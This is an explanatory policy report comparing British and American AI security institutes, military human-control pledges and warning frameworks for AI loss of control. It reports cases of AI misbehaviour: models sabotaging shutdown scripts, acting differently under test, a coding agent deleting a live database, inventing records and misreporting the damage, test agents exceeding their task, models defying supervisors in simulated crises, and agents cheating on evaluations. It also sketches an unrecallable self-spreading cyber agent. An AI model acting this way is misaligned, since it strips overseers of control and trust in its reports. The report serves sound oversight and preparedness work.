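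The British institute's work on loss of control seems to have grown. In July 2025, five months after the speech in Munich, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to find ways to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. The project began with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. That is roughly twice the American centre's total annual budget, although the grants run for longer than a year and not all the money comes from the British government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the project among the institute's key actions, next to coordination with the National Cyber Security Centre. Few measures by any security body aim so directly at misalignment, rather than at theft or misuse.

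The institute's own researchers have concentrated on oversight, meaning people's ability to audit a model before release, monitor it in use, and investigate when something goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how that ability might erode as AI takes on longer tasks with less supervision. The Model Transparency and Situational Awareness teams produced the work, drawing on 25 interviews with experts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*.

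Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported on the institute's tests of frontier models before their release. Many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The AI Security Institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), gives the reason for concern as "Alignment is not solved". Testing a model before release usually requires its developer's cooperation, so these results presumably concern companies that Britain is friendly with, not a hostile state.

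On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter at some length.

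The Prime Minister's Office published the letter the next day, and Burnham repeated its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. He wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*), and he hopes for an accord when Britain hosts the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In securitization theory this is still only the argument, since the other governments it addresses have not yet accepted it. But a head of government is making it, and the danger he describes is the technology itself.

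### Work on computer attacks

None of this has displaced the more usual security work. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, with cyberattacks, chemistry and biology among the main subjects. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in under five months, or growing more than fivefold a year.

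The AI Security Institute also compares Chinese models with the frontier. It estimates that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap measures how soon dangerous abilities become available to anyone who can download a model, which matters whichever country the model comes from.

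Research on cyberattacks and research on loss of control also overlap. A model that can break into networks unaided is more useful to criminals, and it would also be harder to contain if it acted against its operators' wishes. The AI Security Institute encountered this overlap in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its own cyber tests went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests to strengthen its security and was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. Accepting a delay for the sake of safety was easier for the institute than it would be for a company, because a government tester doesn't lose customers to a rival when it stops for two months.

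### The American centre since 2025

The American centre's best-known work under its new name was on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. This finding is useful to businesses choosing a model, but it concerns how outsiders can misuse an agent, not whether a model, Chinese or American, pursues goals of its own.

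Later in 2025 the centre's staff described AI agents that cheated on tests, for instance by finding the answers on the internet. They treated this mainly as an obstacle to accurate measurement. Such cheating is a mild example of a system doing something its operators did not intend, so the centre could evidently study this kind of misbehaviour under the heading of demonstrable risks. The work was small compared with the British programme.

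The American centre then stopped publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that in August Congress began asking why. The centre may still be testing models in private, but similar secrecy delayed action on unsafe nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

The centre has also lacked a steady leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress set aside the same amount in 2024, under President Biden, so the new name did not cause the shortage.

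Members of Congress from both parties want to strengthen the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorization only permits the spending, and Congress has to vote the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than the British institute's budget, but withdrew it. The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

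By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, and NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now has that title too.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Define AI risks and advise on reducing them |
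| Emphasis in the 2025 announcement | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | "Demonstrable" risks, foreign models, competition |
| Yearly budget in 2026 | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | By its own account, the largest government team in the field | A small staff, with departures and no permanent director |
| Research in 2026 | Oversight, alignment, cyberattacks, persuasion | Publication had stopped by August |
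| Place in government | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department |

### Explanations for the divergence

The British government put the word "security" in its institute's name, yet concern about loss of control fared better there than in the United States. Lutnick also spoke of national security, and the two announcements differed more in where they said the danger came from than in whether they mentioned security. Kyle wrote that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," and instructed the institute to test models of any origin. Lutnick connected security with adversaries and with American "dominance" of technical standards. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that every security framing displaces concern about loss of control, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that a framing built around a rival does.

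Political leadership accounts for much of what happened in Washington. A committee of Congress voted unanimously to support the centre, while the administration went through two directors in about three months. In Britain the institute began under a Conservative prime minister and continued under two Labour ones. British ministers were enthusiastic about growth, and in February 2025 they announced the institute's new name together with an agreement under which Anthropic would help the economy grow. The institute's researchers still worked on misalignment.

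That suggests staffing mattered. The AI Security Institute had enough researchers to keep teams on a subject that its minister had mentioned only as an afterthought. The American centre was much smaller and would have struggled to do this even under a sympathetic administration. But good researchers tend to stay where funding and leadership are secure, so the quality of the staff partly results from the other differences between the two bodies.

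Legal standing explains less of the difference between the two institutes than one might expect. The American centre has no law of its own to protect it, but the British institute is also just a unit of a government department, and Burnham could move it in a reorganization. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks and to develop ways of reducing them, and it is not a regulator.

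Both bodies also moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Burnham made the move openly and then published the institute's warning. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped that the centre would gain prominence and money. The British experience suggests that this hope is reasonable if the findings stay public.

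Britain is also not a serious contender to build superintelligence first, which may matter more than the other differences. Its government therefore has no lead to lose by saying that AI might escape control, and the companies it would have to restrain are mostly American. Sears's theory was about rivalry between great powers, so Britain's attention to the common danger is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would behave under the same kind of framing.

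Two cases are too few to choose between so many explanations, because the countries differ in leadership, money, staff and stake in the AI race. Institutes that kept "safety" in their names, such as the Australian AI Safety Institute, would make useful additional cases. Even if Congress passed the House bill, it would be a poor test of the name's effect, because the centre would gain the word "security", a legal basis and twice the authorized money at the same time.

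## Human control in military and nuclear agreements

Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. Military and nuclear documents have contained similar wording for years. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have promised in some form to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and in November 2026 Xi Jinping asked for AI itself to stay under human control. Most of these statements cover something narrower than loss of control of AI, so they do not show that security policy has absorbed the concern at the highest level.

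### Approving an act, commanding a weapon, stopping a system

One way to control an AI weapon is to have an officer approve each target the system finds before the weapon fires. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, calls this having a human in the loop, following a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A human "on the loop" can interrupt the weapon but does not have to approve each shot.

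To have meaningful control over a weapon, a commander has to know roughly what it will do, where and for how long, and be able to call it off. An officer who approves a strike without any idea of how the system picked the target has little control.

Loss of control means that society loses the ability to correct or stop an AI system. This ability does not depend on who built the system or what its operators approved, so a country can lose it even if every officer follows the rules on approval.

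People can also keep control of a weapon without being in the loop. Some warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The crew can still switch the guns off, and the guns cannot copy themselves to another ship.

Governments seldom specify which kind of control they mean. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity on national positions or on the definitions of "human-in-the-loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control". Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. The objection suits Russia, which opposes new limits on autonomous weapons, but the term does lack a clear legal definition.

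### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive lets a weapon select and attack targets by itself if senior officials have reviewed it, before development and again before use, though people often think a human must approve every attack. The appropriate judgment may be one a commander made hours earlier, when launching the weapon.

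The directive is mainly about a commander's control over a weapon. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request new instructions. The 2023 revision also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. This is close to the ability people would lose if they lost control of AI.

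But the directive binds only the American armed forces, which check their own compliance. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive also exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, which include the weapons that would be hardest to recall once released.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because the wording includes "informing", people must also stay involved in producing warnings of a missile attack. A computer that generates such a warning strongly influences what a president does, even though it doesn't make the decision.

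Joe Biden and Xi agreed on less when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. This commitment covers the decision but not the warning that leads to it. China could let an AI system interpret its satellite data without anyone checking the result and still honor it.

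In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the leading powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission was set up to win a technological contest and warned about China, but it still proposed a common limit.

China had resisted any public declaration until the Lima meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, while the Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for itself a month earlier. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Each side therefore gave up only something it did not want to do.

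The Trump administration kept the American policy. In May 2026 it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Congress has endorsed a weaker version, which refers only to human action in executing those decisions. These commitments rely on each government keeping its word, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle.

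A requirement for human approval also assumes that the system obeys when a person refuses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study that put twelve language models in simulated crises, where some carried out nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Nobody has connected such a model to real missiles, but a promise about who decides would not protect against a system that acted after a person refused approval.

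### Declarations, summits and votes

The broadest of the military texts is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls on endorsing states to be able to detect unintended behaviour in military AI and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system, and to train personnel not to trust it too readily. These measures too concern control over a weapon, including some ability to stop it. A February 2023 version included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, left it out.

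The United States had presented the early version in The Hague at the first in a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second summit, in South Korea in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that restored the nuclear promise in nearly its 2022 wording. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, both the United States and China declined to join the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegate still explained his country's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" there.

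The United Nations General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons since 2023. Its first resolution on them passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second, in 2024, by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia opposed both and China abstained. The United States supported both, but in 2025 it voted with Russia against the next one in committee. The resolutions ask for reports and consultations and do not ban anything. Supporters of a treaty usually want meaningful human control over each weapon's use of force, and their main concern is machines that kill people without human judgment. A treaty on those terms could prevent much harm but still have no effect on an AI system that escaped from a company's data centre.

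### Three accounts of the talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also told NBC that guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what a minimal level was, he replied that they had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026). The same day he rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Because he left "guardrails" undefined, his account does not commit either country to any kind of human control.

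Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on television the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. "SI" in them is the administration's term for AI. Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

- humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
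- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The scope narrows from any decision to the launch of a large operation. Someone would have to define "major", and a cyberattack might not count as major until its damage became clear. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since someone who is notified and given a minute to object is still involved. At most, Bessent was describing human approval of a single act.

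He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip and said competition would not affect it. But he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In his account, the response to the danger from AI itself is a rule about launching operations, while the response to the danger from China is to keep racing.

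In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is the broadest wording of the three. It does not mention military decisions, and it is the only one that could cover an AI system that nobody can stop. However, it is Xi's own statement and not a joint commitment. The article says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but does not use that word for human control of AI.

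Xi may mean AI's obedience to the party when he talks about control. Thorbecke points out that the Chinese leadership has little reason to tolerate machines that threaten the party's rule. This gives the party a strong motive to prevent loss of control, but its idea of an obedient system might frighten everyone else. The governance framework that Beijing released in September 2026 explicitly adds the risk of losing control, which is some sign that Chinese officials also have the safety problem in mind.

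Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview, but China's written account omits it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Two months earlier, both governments had announced in writing an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. China's omission of the military agreement in November therefore suggests that the leaders had agreed on less than Bessent implied.

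None of these commitments gives one country a way to check what another is doing.

| Commitment | What people should control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | Autonomous weapons, except cyber capabilities | The American armed forces |
| American, British and French pledge, 2022 | Actions that inform or execute a nuclear decision | Three governments, by their own promise |
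| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI, including the means to deactivate it | States that endorse it, without legal force |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Two governments, by their own promise |
| UN resolutions, 2023–2025 | The use of force by autonomous weapons, still under discussion | Nobody |
| Trump–Xi talks, 2026, in Bessent's account | The launch of major military operations | Unclear, and China's written account omits it |

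### An approved release that nobody can recall

Suppose a government has an AI agent that can break into computer networks on its own and copy itself from one to the next. During a crisis, an officer reads a plan to attack an enemy's electricity grid, takes legal advice, and approves the agent's release. So far, a human has made the decision and followed every rule about approval.

The agent spreads widely because its designers did not want the enemy to end the attack by cleaning one machine. Some copies reach a company that also supplies hospitals in neutral countries. The officer then orders a recall, but a few copies have lost their connection and never receive the order. Others ignore it because the designers taught the agent to distrust commands that the enemy might have forged. This is a version of the bomb designers' problem with always and never, since a recall signal that always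 works for the owner may also work for the opponent. The agent keeps attacking, and the officer who approved its release has no more power over it than anyone else.

A recall has to be almost complete to work. If each copy made one more copy every hour and never ran out of vulnerable machines, a single copy would become nearly 17 million in a day. If defenders then deleted 99.9 per cent of them, the remaining 17,000 or so would grow back to nearly 17 million in ten hours. Real outbreaks slow down as vulnerable machines become scarce, but the officer approved only one copy at one moment.

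Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that both groups who should worry about these agents have neglected them. AI safety researchers write about a future superintelligence and are vague about how it would cause damage, while specialists in military ethics concentrate on armed robots. Dubber and Lazar consider cyber agents more dangerous than robots because software can replicate and doesn't need fuel, ammunition or repairs. A robot that escaped its operators would soon need all three, so its escape would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe.

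Dubber and Lazar also think states have incentives to field agents as soon as they can, even without full testing. Many states already see attacks on electricity, fuel and water as a way to coerce their enemies. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate without orders if the state's leaders were dead or cut off. An agent that no one could recall would suit that purpose.

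In June 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the main obstacle was planning reliably across a whole operation, and expected states to overcome it long before anyone built a superintelligence. The British AI Security Institute's tests on increasingly long cyber tasks have since shown that this obstacle has shrunk.

Ordinary malware has already spread further than its makers intended. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. Nobody recalled it as it spread to companies in dozens of countries, including Russia's state oil company, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya had no goals and could not adapt, so defenders could study it once and block it everywhere, whereas an AI agent might change its methods when defenders changed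 theirs.

One substantial reason for doubt is that the strongest AI models need expensive chips, so an agent cannot run such a model on a hospital's office computers. If copies of the agent have to consult a central model, their owner can stop them by switching that model off. This safeguard fails if a model small enough to run on ordinary machines is good enough, or if the agent gets into a data centre and uses the chips there. Whether anyone can recall an agent therefore depends on how engineers build it, which no officer can change when giving approval.

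Designers can also set limits in advance. The Stuxnet worm, for example, contained a date after which it would stop spreading. An agent that could rewrite its own code might remove such a date, so its makers would have to show that it would not. This is a question about misalignment, and none of the international texts requires makers to address it.

Dubber and Lazar propose keeping these agents out of the hands of rogue groups, developing AI that can fight them, and maintaining manual backups for essential services. The backups would work even if every attempt to recall the agents had failed, so they are more relevant to loss of control than any rule about who may authorize a nuclear launch.

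### When approval becomes a reflex

Even for single acts, approval protects people only if the person approving might say no. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly concluded that it was false. The satellite system had registered sunlight on clouds as a launch. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes the usual lesson as keeping humans in the loop and protecting the time between the alert and the action. But Petrov also had a reason for doubt, because the system showed only five missiles and a real attack would have been much larger. An officer who received a more plausible false warning might not have hesitated.

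In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the jet down, killing both men on board. British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. A human was in the loop throughout, but this training had removed most of the human's value as a check on the system.

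The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested trust in automation in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Some volunteers had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events that it didn't report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Training may therefore help, though survey answers may not predict how people would act when deciding whether to fire a missile.

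In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied that a machine chose its targets and said analysts had to examine each one independently.

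New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* is sceptical of the general charge that operators stop thinking when they use AI. It does not claim to know from outside whether this has happened to operators of Lavender or of the American system Maven, and considers it possible that the software simply makes them much better at their work. It argues that decisions made with AI should be compared with how people decide now, and that an American president deciding about nuclear weapons in a crisis might do better with AI's help than without it. This is a fair point about advice, but if the president does use AI's help, the signature on the order proves very little about human control, because it does not show whether the president weighed the advice or merely accepted it.

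All this evidence is about people approving the actions of systems that were working to help them. A misaligned system could choose what to show the officer and when, and if it were seeking approval, it would have a strong incentive to make the decision look urgent.

### False comfort or a first step

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". Thorbecke calls the November understanding "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries. Such remarks reflect a fear that a leader who can announce an agreement on human control will feel less pressure to do anything harder, and that voters will assume the problem is being dealt with. Bessent's presentation of the Shenzhen talks as a major achievement gives this fear some support. If officials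 come to understand "loss of control" as a question about launch authority, which they have already answered, they will have redefined the concern.

Defenders of narrow agreements usually reply that these are verifiable first steps and open a channel for more. The claim about verification is weak. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Trained experts on both sides could repeat the measurement. Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure when a state promises that a human will decide. They might watch an exercise in which an officer approves a launch, but the same computers could run without the officer the next day. Methods for examining AI models' internals are not yet good enough to settle the question either. *Artificial intelligence and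 nuclear weapons* (2025) concludes that states should also limit themselves without waiting for agreements they can verify.

The claim that narrow agreements open a channel has better support, though its history is mixed. The Edge Singapore reports that in 2024 Sullivan called human control over nuclear use "a good place to start". Yet the Lima statement did not keep official talks on AI safety going. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the US and China stopped them for about two years. The change of president probably contributed more to the pause than any weakness in the text. The South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet* reports that in May 2026, before the talks resumed, Chinese analysts still thought Trump and Xi could build on the statement, so the 2024 promise had at least survived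 as a starting point that neither government needed to defend again.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control in the strict sense and point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals exchange information without agreeing to limits. Thorbecke similarly wants the talks to teach each side enough about what the other fears, and how it is responding, that suspicion is no longer an excuse to race. Both governments would have to keep the talks separate from their trade disputes. That will be difficult, because commentators close to Chinese state television have already warned that safety talks could be another way to hold China back.

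A modest agreement could still address loss of control directly. Each government could promise not to release a self-spreading agent unless its own engineers had shown that they could recall it, and to warn the other at once if a recall failed. Neither could verify the other's tests, but the promise to warn would be easier to judge than any promise about a human in the loop, because a government that found the agent in its country's networks would know whether the other had warned it.

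## Plans to detect and respond to loss of control as a security threat

Before a government can warn its rivals about an AI agent it cannot recall, someone must notice that the recall failed. Intelligence services and emergency planners do similar work for other dangers, and since 2024 several research groups have applied their methods to AI that acts on its own. In February 2024 Gladstone called for a warning framework, and in July Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the federal government prepare for three kinds of AI emergency, including loss of control.

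These plans are the strongest evidence that security specialists can absorb concern about loss of control, because the plans treat the AI itself as the danger, regardless of who built it. But most of them come from private institutes, and Congress has turned very little of this work into law.

### Artificial entities on a list of five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate subcommittee RAND's list of what AGI could do to national security:

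1. It might suddenly give one country a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it.
3. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act so independently that it becomes an actor on the world stage, which Mitre called an artificial entity.
5. The race to build it might lead to conflict.

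Loss of control is the extreme form of the fourth problem. Mitre described an AGI that escapes confinement, acts across computer networks in ways its designers did not intend, and resists being turned off. Mitre suggested judging the Pentagon's next defence strategy against all five problems, so a strategy that covered only China and terrorists would fail on one of them.

The list does not show which problem should come first. According to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a briefing Mitre gave in June, progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. For instance, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon before its rivals has less time to make sure it can control the system.

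### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

In spring 2025 RAND began testing how officials might respond to a loss of control of AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

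Every group tried to work out who was responsible. If China had attacked, the players wanted an assertive response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both. A government that wrongly blamed China might lose the partner it most needed while the agents kept spreading. It was reasonable to suspect a state, since states already carry out cyberattacks. The players changed their plans when the organizers told them the truth after a week, but a real investigation might take longer or never reach an answer.

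The players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres. All four groups wanted a way to talk to China about rogue AI before a crisis. China may have officials ready for that conversation. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

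The players concluded that the United States had no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the game. That judgement partly reflects the scenario, since its designers chose how far the agents had spread. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

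Extreme measures seem unlikely to make up for a late start. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined destroying electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports the conclusion that none of the three is reliable and all could do enormous damage.

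This makes early detection much more valuable. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists did not agree on the best warning signs, and that nobody had set a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### How the warning framework works

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published a framework meant to fill part of this gap. It adapts the four-step indications-and-warning method, which American intelligence developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups.

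1. Analysts list indicators, which are behaviours that could mean an AI system is on the way to escaping control.
2. They look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours in laboratories or in ordinary use.
3. They combine the indications into a warning level.
4. Decision-makers use the level to judge when to intervene.

The institute proposes seven indicators.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | Example in the institute's report |
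|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing aligned | Models acted differently when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the few users they could manipulate |
| Deception | Gives people false beliefs | A coding agent invented thousands of records |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
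| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access or help beyond its limits | None of the eleven sets of cases carries this label |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | A game-playing agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect |
| Drift | Gradually becomes less aligned in use | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

The shutdown experiment bears directly on loss of control, but the drift example is much weaker evidence because OpenAI was updating ChatGPT during the period studied, which could explain the change. The institute also counts security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralization, although people don't treat similar flaws in human-written code as a sign that the programmer had the wrong goals.

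The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the behaviours. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 they appear occasionally in ordinary use. Level 3 means several incidents show a consistent pattern, or one system shows two indicators together. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale.

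Ritika Verma, one of the framework's designers, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. By level 4 they may be losing that ability, so a government that waited until then to act might be too late.

The institute intends to monitor the risk itself and names no one else to do so, but as a private body it cannot make a company hand over records of what its AI agents did. It also does not assign an action to each level or take a position on which level the world has reached.

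### One deception case, from observation to decision

In 2025 a programmer's AI coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and delayed the recovery by wrongly telling the programmer that the deletion was irreversible.

Deception was on the list of indicators, so an analyst would record this as a sign of it. The institute also sees signs of scheming and self-preservation, and infers that the agent hid its mistake to keep people from intervening. That is possible, but a language model can also invent data and make false claims about its work because its training favoured answers that look complete. The user suffers the same harm either way, but the system is working against the people who oversee it only in the first case.

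Choosing a warning level is harder. As an isolated incident in ordinary use, the case belongs at level 2. It also shows more than one indicator in the same system, which points to level 3. On the institute's reading, it involves concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in a single case, all of which are signs of level 4. The wording does not make clear whether level 4 requires all its signs or only some, so two careful analysts could disagree about whether this was an odd accident or an emergency.

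The levels also depend on the number of incidents rather than their rate per task. Suppose AI agents perform a billion tasks a day and deceive their users in one of every ten million, which makes 100 incidents a day. If use then grows tenfold while deception becomes five times rarer, there will be 200 a day. The warning level might rise even though each agent had become safer. An official worried about total damage would still want to know the number of incidents, but the rate is a better guide to whether alignment is improving.

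The framework does not cover the decision itself, but a simple rule could. A company might have one day to report any case in which an agent concealed a destructive action. A government office would check whether other customers had seen the same thing. After a second confirmed case, the company would remove the agent's ability to change live databases until engineers had explained the behaviour.

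That rule needs an office with the power to enforce it. The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI emergencies, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents. But it says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### The Loss of Control Playbook

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It puts more weight on what people allow an AI system to do than on what the system is inclined to do. The paper distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how much harm an event causes and how hard it is to stop.

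- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, ending in human extinction.

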